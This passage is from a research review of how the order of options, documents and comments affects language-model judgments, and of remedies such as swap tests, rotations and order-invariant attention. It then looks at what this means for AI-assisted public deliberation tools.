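The direction of the effect is more predictable in some settings. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that, across the models tested, the preference for early options grew as the list got longer. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), a Qwen model that chose between images still preferred the first one after several changes to the prompt. It chose the first image 45% of the time when it no longer had to rank them all, and 52% when arbitrary codes replaced the letters. Choosing evenly would have given 28%.

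The effect of a question's wording can also carry over from one kind of item to another. Blumer and colleagues found that a wording that pushed a model towards the first baby name was likely to push it towards the first city as well. Testing a prompt on one kind of item therefore gives some evidence of how it will behave on another, but not enough to replace a test on the second.

### The same disagreement in ten wordings

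*Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) tested how much wording alone can change the size of an order effect by keeping the model and the underlying disagreement fixed. It used Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. The model read two short documents that recommended different answers to the same question, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two ways of managing a project. In some conditions the documents had bland labels, and in others one was an official guideline and the other a newer team update.

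The model might answer "Waterfall" because it tends to choose that word, because it is biased towards the source recommending it, or because of where the document appears in the prompt. Fitch separated these influences by testing each pair of words in four versions of the prompt. In each version, e is the natural logarithm of the odds that the model answers "Waterfall" rather than "Agile", so zero means even odds. The values in the last column are invented examples.

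| Version | First document | Second document | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | 1.1 |
| e₂ | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | 1.7 |
| e₃ | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.3 |
| e₄ | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −0.9 |

Three contrasts then give the size of each influence:

word preference = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4

source label = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4

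position = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4

The update recommends Waterfall in e₁ and e₂, so the second formula compares those versions with the other two. Waterfall comes last in e₁ and e₄, so the third formula is negative if the model favours the first document. The example values give a word preference of 0.4, a label effect of 1.0 and a position effect of −0.3. A fourth contrast, (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄) / 4, is a check and should be close to zero.

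A plain swap test would use only e₁ and e₂. It would find the same position effect here, but it would also show Waterfall winning both times, with an average of 1.4. We might attribute the whole 1.4 to trust in the update, although 0.4 of it comes from a preference for the word.

The model favoured the first document in all ten conditions, but the position effect ranged from −0.172 to −0.884. If the model would otherwise be evenly split, it would choose the first document with a probability of 54% at the weakest effect and 71% at the strongest (odds of about 1.2 to 1 and 2.4 to 1). Because these figures measure the shift from an even split, moving a document from last place to first has twice the effect on the log scale, which multiplies its odds by between 1.4 and 5.9.

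The effect was strongest when the labels were bland and the two documents were identical except for the recommended answer. It was weakest when the labels named the kind of source and the documents used different sentences. Fitch also tested whether the model was just copying a repeated phrase, "is" followed by the answer. Removing that phrase under bland labels strengthened the preference for the first document, which counts against the copying explanation.

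Fitch's description of the variation as at least fivefold is too confident, because the 95% intervals for the strongest and weakest conditions are compatible with a factor of about 2.5. The conditions with reworded documents averaged over two arrangements of the wording, while those with identical documents had only one, so the design may have contributed to the difference. But even a factor of 2.5 would make it unwise to quote a single figure for this model's position bias.

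Fitch's other main result is that source labels outweighed position by about four to one. This ratio comes from a condition where the label effect was 1.054, in favour of the update, and the position effect was 0.265, in favour of the first document. Each document's text also matched its label, so we can't tell how much of the label effect came from the label alone. The ratio also depends on the wording. When the repeated phrase was present, the label effect fell to about 0.52 and the position effect to 0.205, a ratio of 2.5 to one.

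These results come from one small model, 13 pairs of English project-management words, and prompts with two short documents and a one-word answer. They can't show how a larger model would weigh two long reports. But the size of an order effect can vary widely even within a single model, so a figure from one prompt can't be relied on for another.

*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found less variation between prompts. It tested six versions of the prompt for judges that score a text by choosing from a list of possible scores. The judges favoured particular places in the list under every version, and the average bias ranged from 0.66 to 1.21 times its size under the standard prompt.

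### Scale, language and reasoning

Order also affects some models more than others when they judge the same material. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged 25% of the pairs inconsistently, Qwen3-4B 44% and Llama3-8B 76%.

Li and colleagues ran the broadest test of what these differences depend on. They compared eight models, including GPT-5.2 and others ranging from Qwen3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to DeepSeek-V4, with 1.6 trillion. In the first task, the models answered multiple-choice questions in English, Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The researchers put the correct option in place A for every question, then in B, C and D. In the second task, the models searched for the one relevant document among twenty, in the same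 languages except Japanese.

The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst positions. The models ran with extended reasoning mode off. For multiple-choice questions in languages other than English, the prompt included an instruction to think step by step.

| Model | English, immediate answer | English, step by step | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish | Documents, average |
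|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
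| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. The smallest model has the largest gap in most columns, but the pattern is weak among the larger models. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 both had larger gaps than Qwen3-8B when the models had to answer immediately in English. Size predicts the gap better when the models think step by step.

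The ranking of models also changes with the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest gap of the eight models when it answered immediately, at 1.6 points. When the researchers put five solved questions before the real one, its gap rose to 10.1 points, and Qwen3-1.7B's rose from 15.3 to 56.9. Li and colleagues suggest that the letters of the correct answers in such examples may be unevenly distributed. GPT-5.2 had the smallest gap with five plain examples but the largest, at 8.1 points, when the five examples also included reasoning.

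Language made a large difference in multiple choice. The average gap across the eight models was about 3.5 points in English, 7.6 in Spanish, 9.5 in Chinese, 10.8 in Japanese and 11.4 in Arabic. No language was the worst for every model. GPT-5.2 did badly in Chinese, while Qwen3-32B was among the steadiest in Chinese but did worst in Arabic. There were about 14,000 questions in English and only 1,425 in each other language, so some of the small gaps may be due to chance, but the gaps of 20 points or more can't be.

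In the document task, the averages were much closer together, from 3.1 points in English to 4.6 in Arabic and Spanish. GPT-5.2's gap in Chinese was 2.7 points, compared with 20.8 in multiple choice. Models generally did best in multiple choice when the correct option came first, but in the document task most did best when the right document was near either end.

Two other studies support testing each language separately. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested three families of image-reading judges and found more position bias outside English in all of them, with about twice as much as in English in two. *Position of Uncertainty* (Menschikov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) compared five languages and concluded that the bias depends mainly on the model and varies somewhat by language. In its tests, Qwen2.5-7B favoured late positions.

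Li and colleagues also report that models with extended reasoning are nearly immune to position bias. The evidence comes from two models by one developer, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and V4's results in the step-by-step test were already fairly even across positions without extended reasoning. To learn why reasoning helped in the document task, they examined 65 questions on which the reasoning version of V3.2 did better than the ordinary version. The ordinary version had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 38% of cases and missed the most relevant document in 28%, and the researchers could not explain the rest.

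Those tasks have a correct answer that reasoning can uncover, but a close legal dispute may not. Order still affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's appeal decisions when the model had a larger thinking budget. The near absence of order effects on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence about how a reasoning model will handle arguments on which competent people disagree.

The accuracy gap also misses changes that cancel out across questions. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) measured accuracy, how often answers changed with the order, and the imbalance between positions, and found that the three measures did not consistently rise and fall together.

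### Are the same items affected?

Two model judges that find the same pairs close should reverse their verdicts on many of the same pairs when the order is swapped, even if they favour opposite positions. This is because order matters most when a choice is close, as the tests of model judges showed. Suppose position adds 0.5 to the log odds of whichever item comes first. If a judge prefers one item by only 0.2, its log odds are 0.7 when it comes first and −0.3 when it comes second, so the verdict flips. If the judge prefers the item by 2, the log odds are 2.5 and 1.5, so the verdict stays the same.

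Work on other kinds of choice supports the first part of this argument. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that order effects occur mostly when a model has no confident preference, and suggests that models express indifference in forced choices by always picking the same position. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (2024) found that order had significantly less effect on questions that models answered correctly.

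But a pair of answers that is hard for one model to judge can be easy for another. When the answers were swapped, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on so few JudgeBench pairs that it can't have done so on most of the pairs where GPT-4o-mini did.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) gives some direct evidence that order effects are only partly shared across model families. It tested 30 models on choices between a short-term and a long-term option, over ten time horizons. The order of the options mattered most at horizons of one to five years for most model families, but at 20 to 50 years for the Claude family. Testing only the other families would therefore not have shown where order matters most for Claude.

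Shaik and colleagues had four small judge models compare the same 534 JudgeBench pairs. Their data could show whether order changes different models' verdicts on the same pairs, but the paper does not report this overlap. Order changed the verdict on 168 pairs for Qwen3-4B and 199 for Qwen3-8B. If the flips were unrelated, about 63 pairs would flip for both models, and the maximum possible is 168.

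It does show that the signs of an unstable verdict can carry over from one benchmark to another within the same model. Predictors built from each judge's internal activity on JudgeBench also worked on MT-Bench without retraining. Given one pair of answers whose verdict flipped and one whose verdict did not, the predictors gave the flipped pair a higher risk score 69% to 85% of the time. All four judges flipped less often on MT-Bench, at 17% to 38%, but their ranking by flip rate stayed the same.

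A majority vote among several models can correct for order effects if each judge's verdict changes with the order on different pairs, but if they all lean the same way on the same close pairs, adding judges only makes the result look more certain. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that judges can agree for the same wrong reason. Their statistical model splits the effect of a changed order into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to each judge. Each part is the same for every item on the log-odds scale, so the model can't show that two judges react to order on different kinds of text.

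### What a published result is good for

Suppose a foundation wants a model to compare grant applications in Spanish, and finds a study in which that model almost never changed its verdict when the order of two English chatbot answers was reversed. The study shows that the model can be consistent when one answer is clearly better. It is weak evidence that the model will be consistent when comparing two good applications, on which the foundation's reviewers might disagree.

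A study that found a large effect can help the foundation decide what to look for, even if the study used another model, but it doesn't justify predicting which applicant will benefit. Correcting for a supposed advantage of first place would increase the bias if the chosen model favours second place.

The foundation should therefore run its own swap test with the exact model version, reasoning setting, prompt and language it plans to use. The sample should include plenty of closely matched applications. It should run each order at least twice to separate order effects from noise.

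Such a test doesn't have to be large. With 200 pairs and a true flip rate of 10%, the measured rate will usually be within about four points of the truth. If 20 pairs flip, a split of 15 to 5 would be just enough to suggest that the model favours one position. A model that flips on none of 100 pairs could still have a true flip rate of 3%.

Changing any part of the setup is a reason to repeat the test. Even an unchanged setup can give different results. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reports two runs of the same comparison on the same day, in which GPT-3.5 chose the first film summary 11% and 49% of the time.

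If researchers published the verdict for every item in each order, others could check whether a new model's verdicts flip on the same items, which they can't tell from an average flip rate.

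## What reduces order effects, and at what cost?

The most dependable remedy is to run the same material in several orders and combine the answers. This works with any model, but each extra order requires another run, and combining the answers doesn't make an unstable verdict stable. People who can modify or retrain a model have other options, one of which completely removes order effects when the model chooses from a list, with almost no downside.

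Telling the model to ignore the order takes even less compute, but it has almost no effect. *Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B on five tasks. Accuracy and consistency across orders changed by less than half a point.

### Both orders of a pair

With two items, we can run the comparison in both orders and accept the verdict only if the same item wins both times. Otherwise we record a tie or ask a person to decide.

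We can also average the two verdicts, which keeps more information if the judge says how much better one item is. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) uses a scale from +2 (the first item is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If q is the judge's preference for item X and b is its preference for whichever item comes first, the verdict is q + b when X comes first and b − q when X comes second. Half the difference between the verdicts is therefore q, and half their sum is b. With verdicts of +2 and then +1, the judge favoured whichever item came first (b = 1.5) but still slightly preferred X (q = 0.5). The formula is less reliable near the ends of the scale, where a judge can't express a stronger preference.

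Running both orders doubles the cost. Lukassen and colleagues still recommend it for typed decision models, which typically cost about 37 times less than a 2026 language-model judge. Ayyagari suggests a cheaper check: swapping only the pairs that are nearly tied. That should find most of the reversals, but a judge's confidence is a poor way to identify nearly tied pairs. For example, Qwen3-8B was almost certain of both its contradictory answers about exercise and cholesterol.

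Soumik tested swapping on two benchmarks. Human preferences were the standard on MT-Bench. LLMBar consists of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. These are the percentages of verdicts that matched the labels when the judge called a tie whenever the two orders disagreed:

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | MT-Bench, both orders with written reasoning and criteria | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
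|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 | 58.8 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.4 | 62.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 | 68.2 | 71.0 | 80.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 83.5 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 66.5 | 60.0 |

Soumik concludes that swapping discards correct verdicts on LLMBar and advises against it for high-stakes evaluation. But the scoring counts a tie as an error whenever one answer is labelled the winner. If a judge's choice reverses with the order, it is right in one order and wrong in the other. Testing a single order therefore credits about half of these pairs by luck, while swapping turns them all into ties and credits none. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points is roughly what we would expect if order changed its verdict on 22% of the pairs. Swapping didn't make GPT-4o a worse judge, and it identifies the disputed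 pairs for anyone who can review them.

Better prompts also leave fewer disputed pairs. Asking Claude for written reasoning and scores on five criteria cut its ties from 32.8% to 12.5%. Asking only for reasoning, with each pair shown in a single order, raised its LLMBar score from 74% to 87%, so swapping doesn't account for all of Claude's improvement.

A judge can also become more consistent by picking a winner less often. Zarei and colleagues had judges compare summaries on one criterion at a time. Adding a tie option and a written analysis cut order-dependent verdicts by 44% to 65%, but the same summary then won in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. The most common result was a tie in both orders. A judge that always called a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless, so a report on consistency should also include how often the judge picked a winner.

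### Rotations and shuffles

Testing every order soon becomes impractical, because five arguments have 120 possible orders and ten have 3,628,800. One alternative is rotation, which creates each new order by moving the first argument to the end. Five arguments give the orders ABCDE, BCDEA, CDEAB, DEABC and EABCD. Each argument appears once in each position, so a general preference for any position cancels out across the five orders.

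The neighbours hardly change, though. A comes directly before B in four of the five lists and never directly before C, D or E. If B looks weak after A, it will have that disadvantage in most of the lists. A better design for four items is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, where each item appears once in each position and directly follows each of the others once. Designs like this exist for any even number of items. An odd number usually needs twice as many lists as items.

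Random shuffles vary both places and neighbours, at the price of sampling error. Suppose a model would recommend closing Mill Street in a share p of all possible orders. If we try K random orders, the standard error of our estimate of p is

√(p(1 − p) / K)

With p = 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14 for 10 shuffles and 0.06 for 50. With 10 shuffles, there is about a 15% chance that closure won't get a majority, even though it would across all orders. With 50, the chance is well under 1%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

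If we only want the average, each run should use a new order. In the earlier example, order moved the rating by a standard deviation of 4.6 points and identical runs varied by 6. The average of 50 runs then has a standard error of 1.1 points if every run uses a different order, and 1.7 if the runs are spread over 10 orders. We need to repeat orders only if we want to separate order effects from the variation between identical runs.

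Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, compared rotations with shuffles. They trained a small model to choose from a list and tested it on seven datasets. Their main measure was the gap between the model's average accuracy and the share of questions it got right in every order tested.

On a general-knowledge test with four options per question, four rotations cut this gap from 9.1 points to 2.5, while four shuffles cut it to 4.3 and eight shuffles to 2.7. On a harder test with ten options, ten rotations left a gap of 8.7 points and eight shuffles left 7.8. With 60 options, 60 rotations left 3.9 points and eight shuffles left 2.8. Rotations therefore seem better for very short lists, and shuffles for longer ones. Liu and colleagues suspect that rotations preserve a bias because they keep the options in the same relative order.

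Long lists are a problem for commercial models too. OpenAI's Decisions API kept 97.8% of its average accuracy in the worst case with four options, but only 44.2% with 151. The measure exaggerates this decline because the researchers tested as many orders as there were options, so a question with 151 options had 151 chances to be answered incorrectly.

### When the orders disagree

Averaging over both orders removes position bias from the total, but it can't show which proposal is better if the model chose only by position. A model that always picks the first proposal will give each one 50% across the two orders, regardless of their quality.

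An average of 70% support for closing Mill Street is also ambiguous. The model may give closure about 70% support in every order, or it may give 100% in 70% of the orders and 0% in the rest. The town council should know which, because in the second case an arbitrary choice of order decides the recommendation. Reporting that "the model recommended closure in 35 of 50 orders" is more honest than reporting that "the model recommends closure".

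Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, measure how far irrelevant changes move a judge's scores, then shrink the scores towards the centre and add random noise, so that such a change is unlikely to move them by more than a set amount. They tested this on formatting and on how judges apply their criteria, not on order. The adjusted scores had correlations of 0.61 to 0.99 with the original rankings.

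The noise seems unnecessary. The guarantee holds for any amount of noise, however small, below a limit, so it must come from the shrinking. But shrinking narrows real differences in quality as much as false ones. For order effects, a count of how many orders lead to each conclusion is easier to understand.

### Summarising in batches

A thousand comments may be too many for one prompt. *BooookScore* (2023) describes two ways to summarise a book that exceeds the context window, and both also work for comments. The model can summarise each part separately and then merge the summaries, or it can keep a running summary and revise it after each part.

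Suppose a town divides 1,000 comments into 20 batches of 50, summarizes each batch, and merges the summaries. The result can still depend on which comments share a batch, the order of the comments within each batch, and the order of the 20 summaries in the merge.

Say 30 of the comments are about wheelchair access to Mill Street. If they are spread evenly across the batches, each batch has one or two, and each batch summary may leave them out as isolated remarks. If they all arrived on the same day, they may make up 60% of a single batch. That batch's summary will probably lead with access, which makes the merged summary much more likely to mention it.

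Assigning comments to batches at random, and repeating the process with new batches, shows how much the assignment affects the result. It also helps if each batch summary counts the comments that make each point. The merge can then add the counts, so one or two comments about access in each batch still add up to 30, whatever the order of the batches. The model can still make mistakes when deciding which comments make the same point.

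*Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) includes relevant passages from the source text in the merge step, either alongside the batch summaries or in place of them. This could restore a point in the commenters' own words if the system selects the right passages.

A running summary resembles step-by-step judgement. With 20 batches, comments in the first go through 19 later revisions and those in the last go through none. If each revision kept 95% of the older detail, only 38% of the detail from the first batch would survive. But early comments may set the themes the model uses to group later ones, so it's hard to predict whether early or late comments will benefit. When the town merges separate summaries, every comment goes through the same two steps, summarising and merging.

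*BooookScore* warns that merging may cause more coherence errors, because the model summarises each part without the full context. That matters more for a novel, where later chapters depend on earlier ones, than for comments that people wrote independently. Merging can also be faster. In *Designing Algorithms Empowered by Language Models* (2024), merging treats the parts independently, so the model can process them at the same time, while a running summary has to take them in order.

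### Correcting for a preferred place

Measuring a model's preference for each position once and subtracting it from every answer would take less computation. Liu and colleagues tested two such corrections. One left the average gap unchanged at 10.4 points, and the other widened it to 12.5. They suggest that most of the order sensitivity varied from question to question, so a single correction for all questions can't remove it. This is consistent with some judges having high flip rates but no preferred position.

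Correcting for position has only partly reduced order effects in document ranking. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) used a model's attention to rank documents and compared the rankings from different input orders. Without correction, agreement was at most 0.285 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Correcting for position doubled the agreement but left it far from 1.

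*Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a negative result from an automated research system. Attention sorting moves the documents that receive the most attention to the end of the prompt, where some models use text best, and repeats this several times. The system tested whether correcting attention for position would make one round enough. With one old Llama-2 model, accuracy was 47.2% after one ordinary round, 55.8% after one corrected round and 70.7% after five ordinary rounds. With another, accuracy was 94.8% after one round, and the correction changed nothing. The 55.8% may be too high, because the system chose its settings on the same questions it used for the test.

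Removing a model's internal signal for position has had some success. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) studied five reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. All five had position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28% across answer positions. The researchers took two sets of examples that differ in an unwanted feature and subtracted one set's average internal vector from the other's. This gave them a direction for the feature, and they removed the part of every vector that lies along it. The unevenness across positions fell significantly in three of the five models, and average accuracy on a general benchmark went from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers did not test whether a chatbot trained with a corrected reward model becomes less sensitive to order.

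### Reading the items as a set

A more thorough remedy is to change attention so that the model processes the items as an unordered set. *Set-LLM* (2025) replaces the usual position numbers and causal mask with an encoding and mask that preserve word order within each item but not the order of the items. Without word order, the model could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

Tree attention, the version that Liu and colleagues tested, lets each option draw on the question and its own text but not on the other options. Every option also starts from the same position number. Only the final token, which makes the choice, can draw on all of them. Nothing in the calculation then depends on how the options are arranged. This table gives the results for the same small model, averaged over the seven datasets:

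| Remedy | Text processed | Average accuracy | Gap to accuracy in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 67.9% | 10.4 points |
| Training twice on reshuffled options | 1× | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Two random shuffles | 2× | 68.3% | 7.0 |
| Eight random shuffles | 8× | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Shortlisting the best options, then rotating them | 14–32× | 68.5% | 0 |
| Reading each option without the question | 1× | 60.5% | 0 |
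| Tree attention, added after training | 1× | 66.8% | 0 |
| Tree attention, used in training | 1× | 67.9% | 0 |

Tree attention made each training step about 20% slower. Answers took about 9% longer on short questions and 45% longer on long documents. Accuracy was much lower when the model read the options without the question, especially when the question asked which option was *not* true.

Most of these options were short, such as answers to multiple-choice questions or names for a customer's request. Long arguments may be harder to process separately, because the model can't use one to interpret another until the final step. In a study by Ebadian and colleagues, models detected planted flaws in research proposals less well when they scored each version separately than when they were given both.

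Other methods let the items draw on each other. According to *RoToR* (2025), one of these, PINE, treats each item in turn as if it came last, so that it can use information from all the others. When Chu and colleagues applied PINE to Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 points and answers became less consistent across orders. An order-invariant model should give the same answer in every order, so either the implementation didn't work as intended or random variation affected the answers.

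Any such method loses information when order carries meaning, as when one speech in a debate answers another. We can restore some of it by adding to the text, for example, a date or a note that a comment replies to comment 14.

With search results, the loss may be small. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) estimated how much each document contributed to a model's answer. The first documents contributed more when the list was in ranked order, but contributions were even across positions when the researchers shuffled it. The simplest explanation is that the models responded to the documents' content and the best documents were at the top of the ranked list.

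### Training the model to ignore order

Training a model on the same examples in several orders can make its answers more consistent but less accurate. Chu and colleagues trained three small models on eight shuffled copies of each example. On one set of maths problems, one of these models, Qwen-2.5-3B, gave its most common answer in 83% of orders, up from 78%, but its accuracy fell from 28% to 19%.

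They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. An answer's reward R is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. G is the average reward for the same question across its eight orders, and B is the average across all the questions in the batch. The credit for each answer is

α(G − B) + (1 − α)(R − G)

The first part favours questions that the model gets right in most orders, and the second favours right answers over wrong ones to the same question. But Chu and colleagues set α to 0.5, which cancels G and leaves (R − B)/2. A right answer then earns the same credit whether the model was right in all eight orders or only in that one. The improvement therefore seems to come from rewarding right answers to shuffled prompts, not from a separate reward for stability.

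The gains were modest. Accuracy rose on every task, by up to 3.8 points. Consistency rose by at most 3.5 points and fell slightly in one case. The models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence of how the best systems would perform.

Wang and colleagues got larger improvements at finding facts. They recorded the probabilities a model gave to each word of its answer when the right document came first, where the model did best, and then trained it to give similar probabilities when that document was elsewhere. Mistral-7B's average accuracy across five positions rose from 64.8% to 71.1%. Its accuracy at the tenth position rose from 60.7% to 71.3%, but at the first position it fell by two points. Training on just 250 examples produced most of the gain, and accuracy stayed fairly even across positions with 50 documents, although the model had been trained with 20.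 For the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the gap between the best and worst positions on one set of questions shrank from 7.2 points to 2.6.

This training depends on knowing which document contains the answer and in which position the model uses it best. Opposing arguments have no such best position, because a position that helps one side hurts the other.

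## What do order effects mean for AI-assisted deliberation?

Public bodies already use language models to turn thousands of contributions into one text, and the order of the contributions can affect that text at several stages of the process. The most direct evidence comes from research on parliamentary debates, which found that models tended to leave out speakers from the middle. The effect of order at most other stages hasn't been tested. Still, shuffling the contributions and running the system several times costs so little that public bodies have no good reason not to require it.

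### The systems in use

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system for finding common ground in small groups. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member of a group, usually of five, writes a private opinion of up to 200 words. One language model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions, and a second model predicts how each person would rank them. The system treats the predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the winners. The participants then rank these statements themselves, criticise the top-ranked one and rank a set of revised versions.

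*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes the predecessor of the Habermas Machine, which received the opinions in a new random order for every statement it drafted. The opinions were also reshuffled in each pass through the training data. The model drafted 16 statements per question, so the winning statement was chosen from drafts based on 16 random orders. This isn't evidence that the Habermas Machine does the same.

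Sensemaker, from Google's Jigsaw unit, handles much larger groups. Warren County, Kentucky, used it in 2025 for its 25-year plan. More than 7,700 residents contributed 3,940 ideas and over a million opinions in a month, according to Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI*. Jigsaw's *Sensemaking Tools Documentation* says that the tool identifies topics, assigns comments to them in batches, summarises each subtopic and then summarises the summaries. The documentation doesn't mention the order in which comments enter a prompt.

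Jigsaw also ran a national conversation that year with about 2,400 Americans, according to *Jigsaw CEO Yasmin Green on the power of AI in polling* (Albergotti, 2025). Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* reports that over 90% of participants felt the summary represented their opinions. That is encouraging, but people who read one summary can't know whether a different input order would have produced a different summary.

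On Polis, participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and software groups people by their votes. Vote totals don't depend on the order of counting, but a report that a language model writes from the statements may depend on the order in which it receives them. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) describes work by the Computational Democracy Project and Anthropic on summarising Polis conversations with language models. It also mentions Talk to the City, a tool that sorts comments into topics and summarises them. A public body that plans to use either should ask how the software orders the comments it gives the model.

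### One comment's route to the report

Suppose the town that is considering whether to close Mill Street to cars runs its consultation on a system that combines these features. A resident writes, "My mother uses a wheelchair and can't reach the pharmacy without a car."

**Time of submission.** Sensemaker leaves statements with fewer than 20 votes out of its sections on common ground and disagreement, because so few votes can mislead. A statement submitted late has less time to reach 20. In Warren County, the average statement received about 250 votes. If statements had arrived evenly over the month and each had collected votes at the same steady rate, only those from about the last day would have missed the threshold. With a tenth as many votes, the rule would have excluded statements from the last 12 days. A platform can reduce this disadvantage by showing new statements to more people.

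Software may also determine when a contribution arrives. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* describes Habermolt, a system in which an AI agent interviews its user and then joins deliberations on the user's behalf, on a schedule the user sets.

Organisers often choose a few opinions to represent the rest. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compared rules for choosing them and found that none was best by every democratic standard. Some rules pick the opinions with the most approval, so the order of the list matters only if the software breaks ties by taking the first one listed. If a language model picks from a long list instead, the position of the wheelchair comment could matter much more.

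When a model classifies comments in batches, the other comments in a batch can affect how it classifies each one. Jigsaw reports that Sensemaker assigns comments to the same topics about 90% of the time when it is run again, so about 100 of 1,000 comments could change topic. The documentation presents this as a test of stability between runs, so the result doesn't show how many more comments would change topic if their order also changed.

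Sensemaker's opening list of themes covers only the five subtopics with the most comments, so moving a single comment to another subtopic can change the list. If access has 31 comments and parking has 30, moving the wheelchair comment from access to parking could drop access from the list.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* proposes a way for the Habermas Machine to serve 1,000 residents. The machine would find common ground at 100 virtual tables of ten people, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Residents could inspect the statement at each level, which is an advantage over one huge prompt, but the final statement may depend on how the residents are grouped.

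In an extreme case, where a bare majority decided at every level, a faction would need six people at a table, six tables in a group and six groups. Those 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people, fewer than 22% of the residents, could determine the outcome if someone seated them carefully. With random seating, they would have a majority at only about one table in a hundred. The Habermas Machine looks for broader agreement than a bare majority, which should make it harder to exploit, but nobody should be able to choose the seating.

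**Comparing candidate statements.** The Habermas Machine's second model uses each person's own opinion to predict how much they would agree with a statement. The resulting rankings give the same winner in whatever order they are counted, except when there is a tie. Order could affect the winner if a developer replaced this model with a chatbot that compares statements side by side, because Zarei and colleagues found that swapping two summaries often changed the verdicts of the judges they tested. Accuracy is another reason to keep the trained model, which predicted people's rankings significantly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to *Habermas Machine*, a review of the study and its supplement.

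People may also favour a statement because of when they see it. The Habermas Machine's predecessor showed participants the candidate statements in random order. Tessler and colleagues tested whether people preferred revised statements only because they came later and had taken more effort. They had 245 people write critiques, then rank statements written with and without those critiques. People still preferred the statements that used the critiques.

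A later version of Jigsaw's tools scores quotes for qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and personal stories, and shows the highest-scoring ones first by default. The wheelchair comment might score well. This order is deliberate, unlike the order of rows in a file, but readers should know the rule behind it so that they don't mistake the first quotes for the most common views.

### Speakers in the middle of a debate

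In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five language models summarise European Parliament debates, then checked whether each summary included every speaker and represented them correctly. These checks can catch errors that general similarity scores can miss, such as reversing a speaker's position or replacing one speaker with another who made the same point.

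All five models tended to leave out speeches from the middle of a debate. Telling them to "give equal attention to all speakers" didn't help. The researchers then had the models summarise each speech separately under fixed headings, including the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals, before combining the results. For every model, this significantly reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle.

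Speaking order in a parliament isn't random, and if senior members tend to speak first or last, a good summary might give them more space. But the speakers were the same under both methods, so the improvement suggests that the models had underrepresented some of them because of when they spoke. The fixed headings may instead have produced the improvement by giving minor speeches nearly as much space as major ones.

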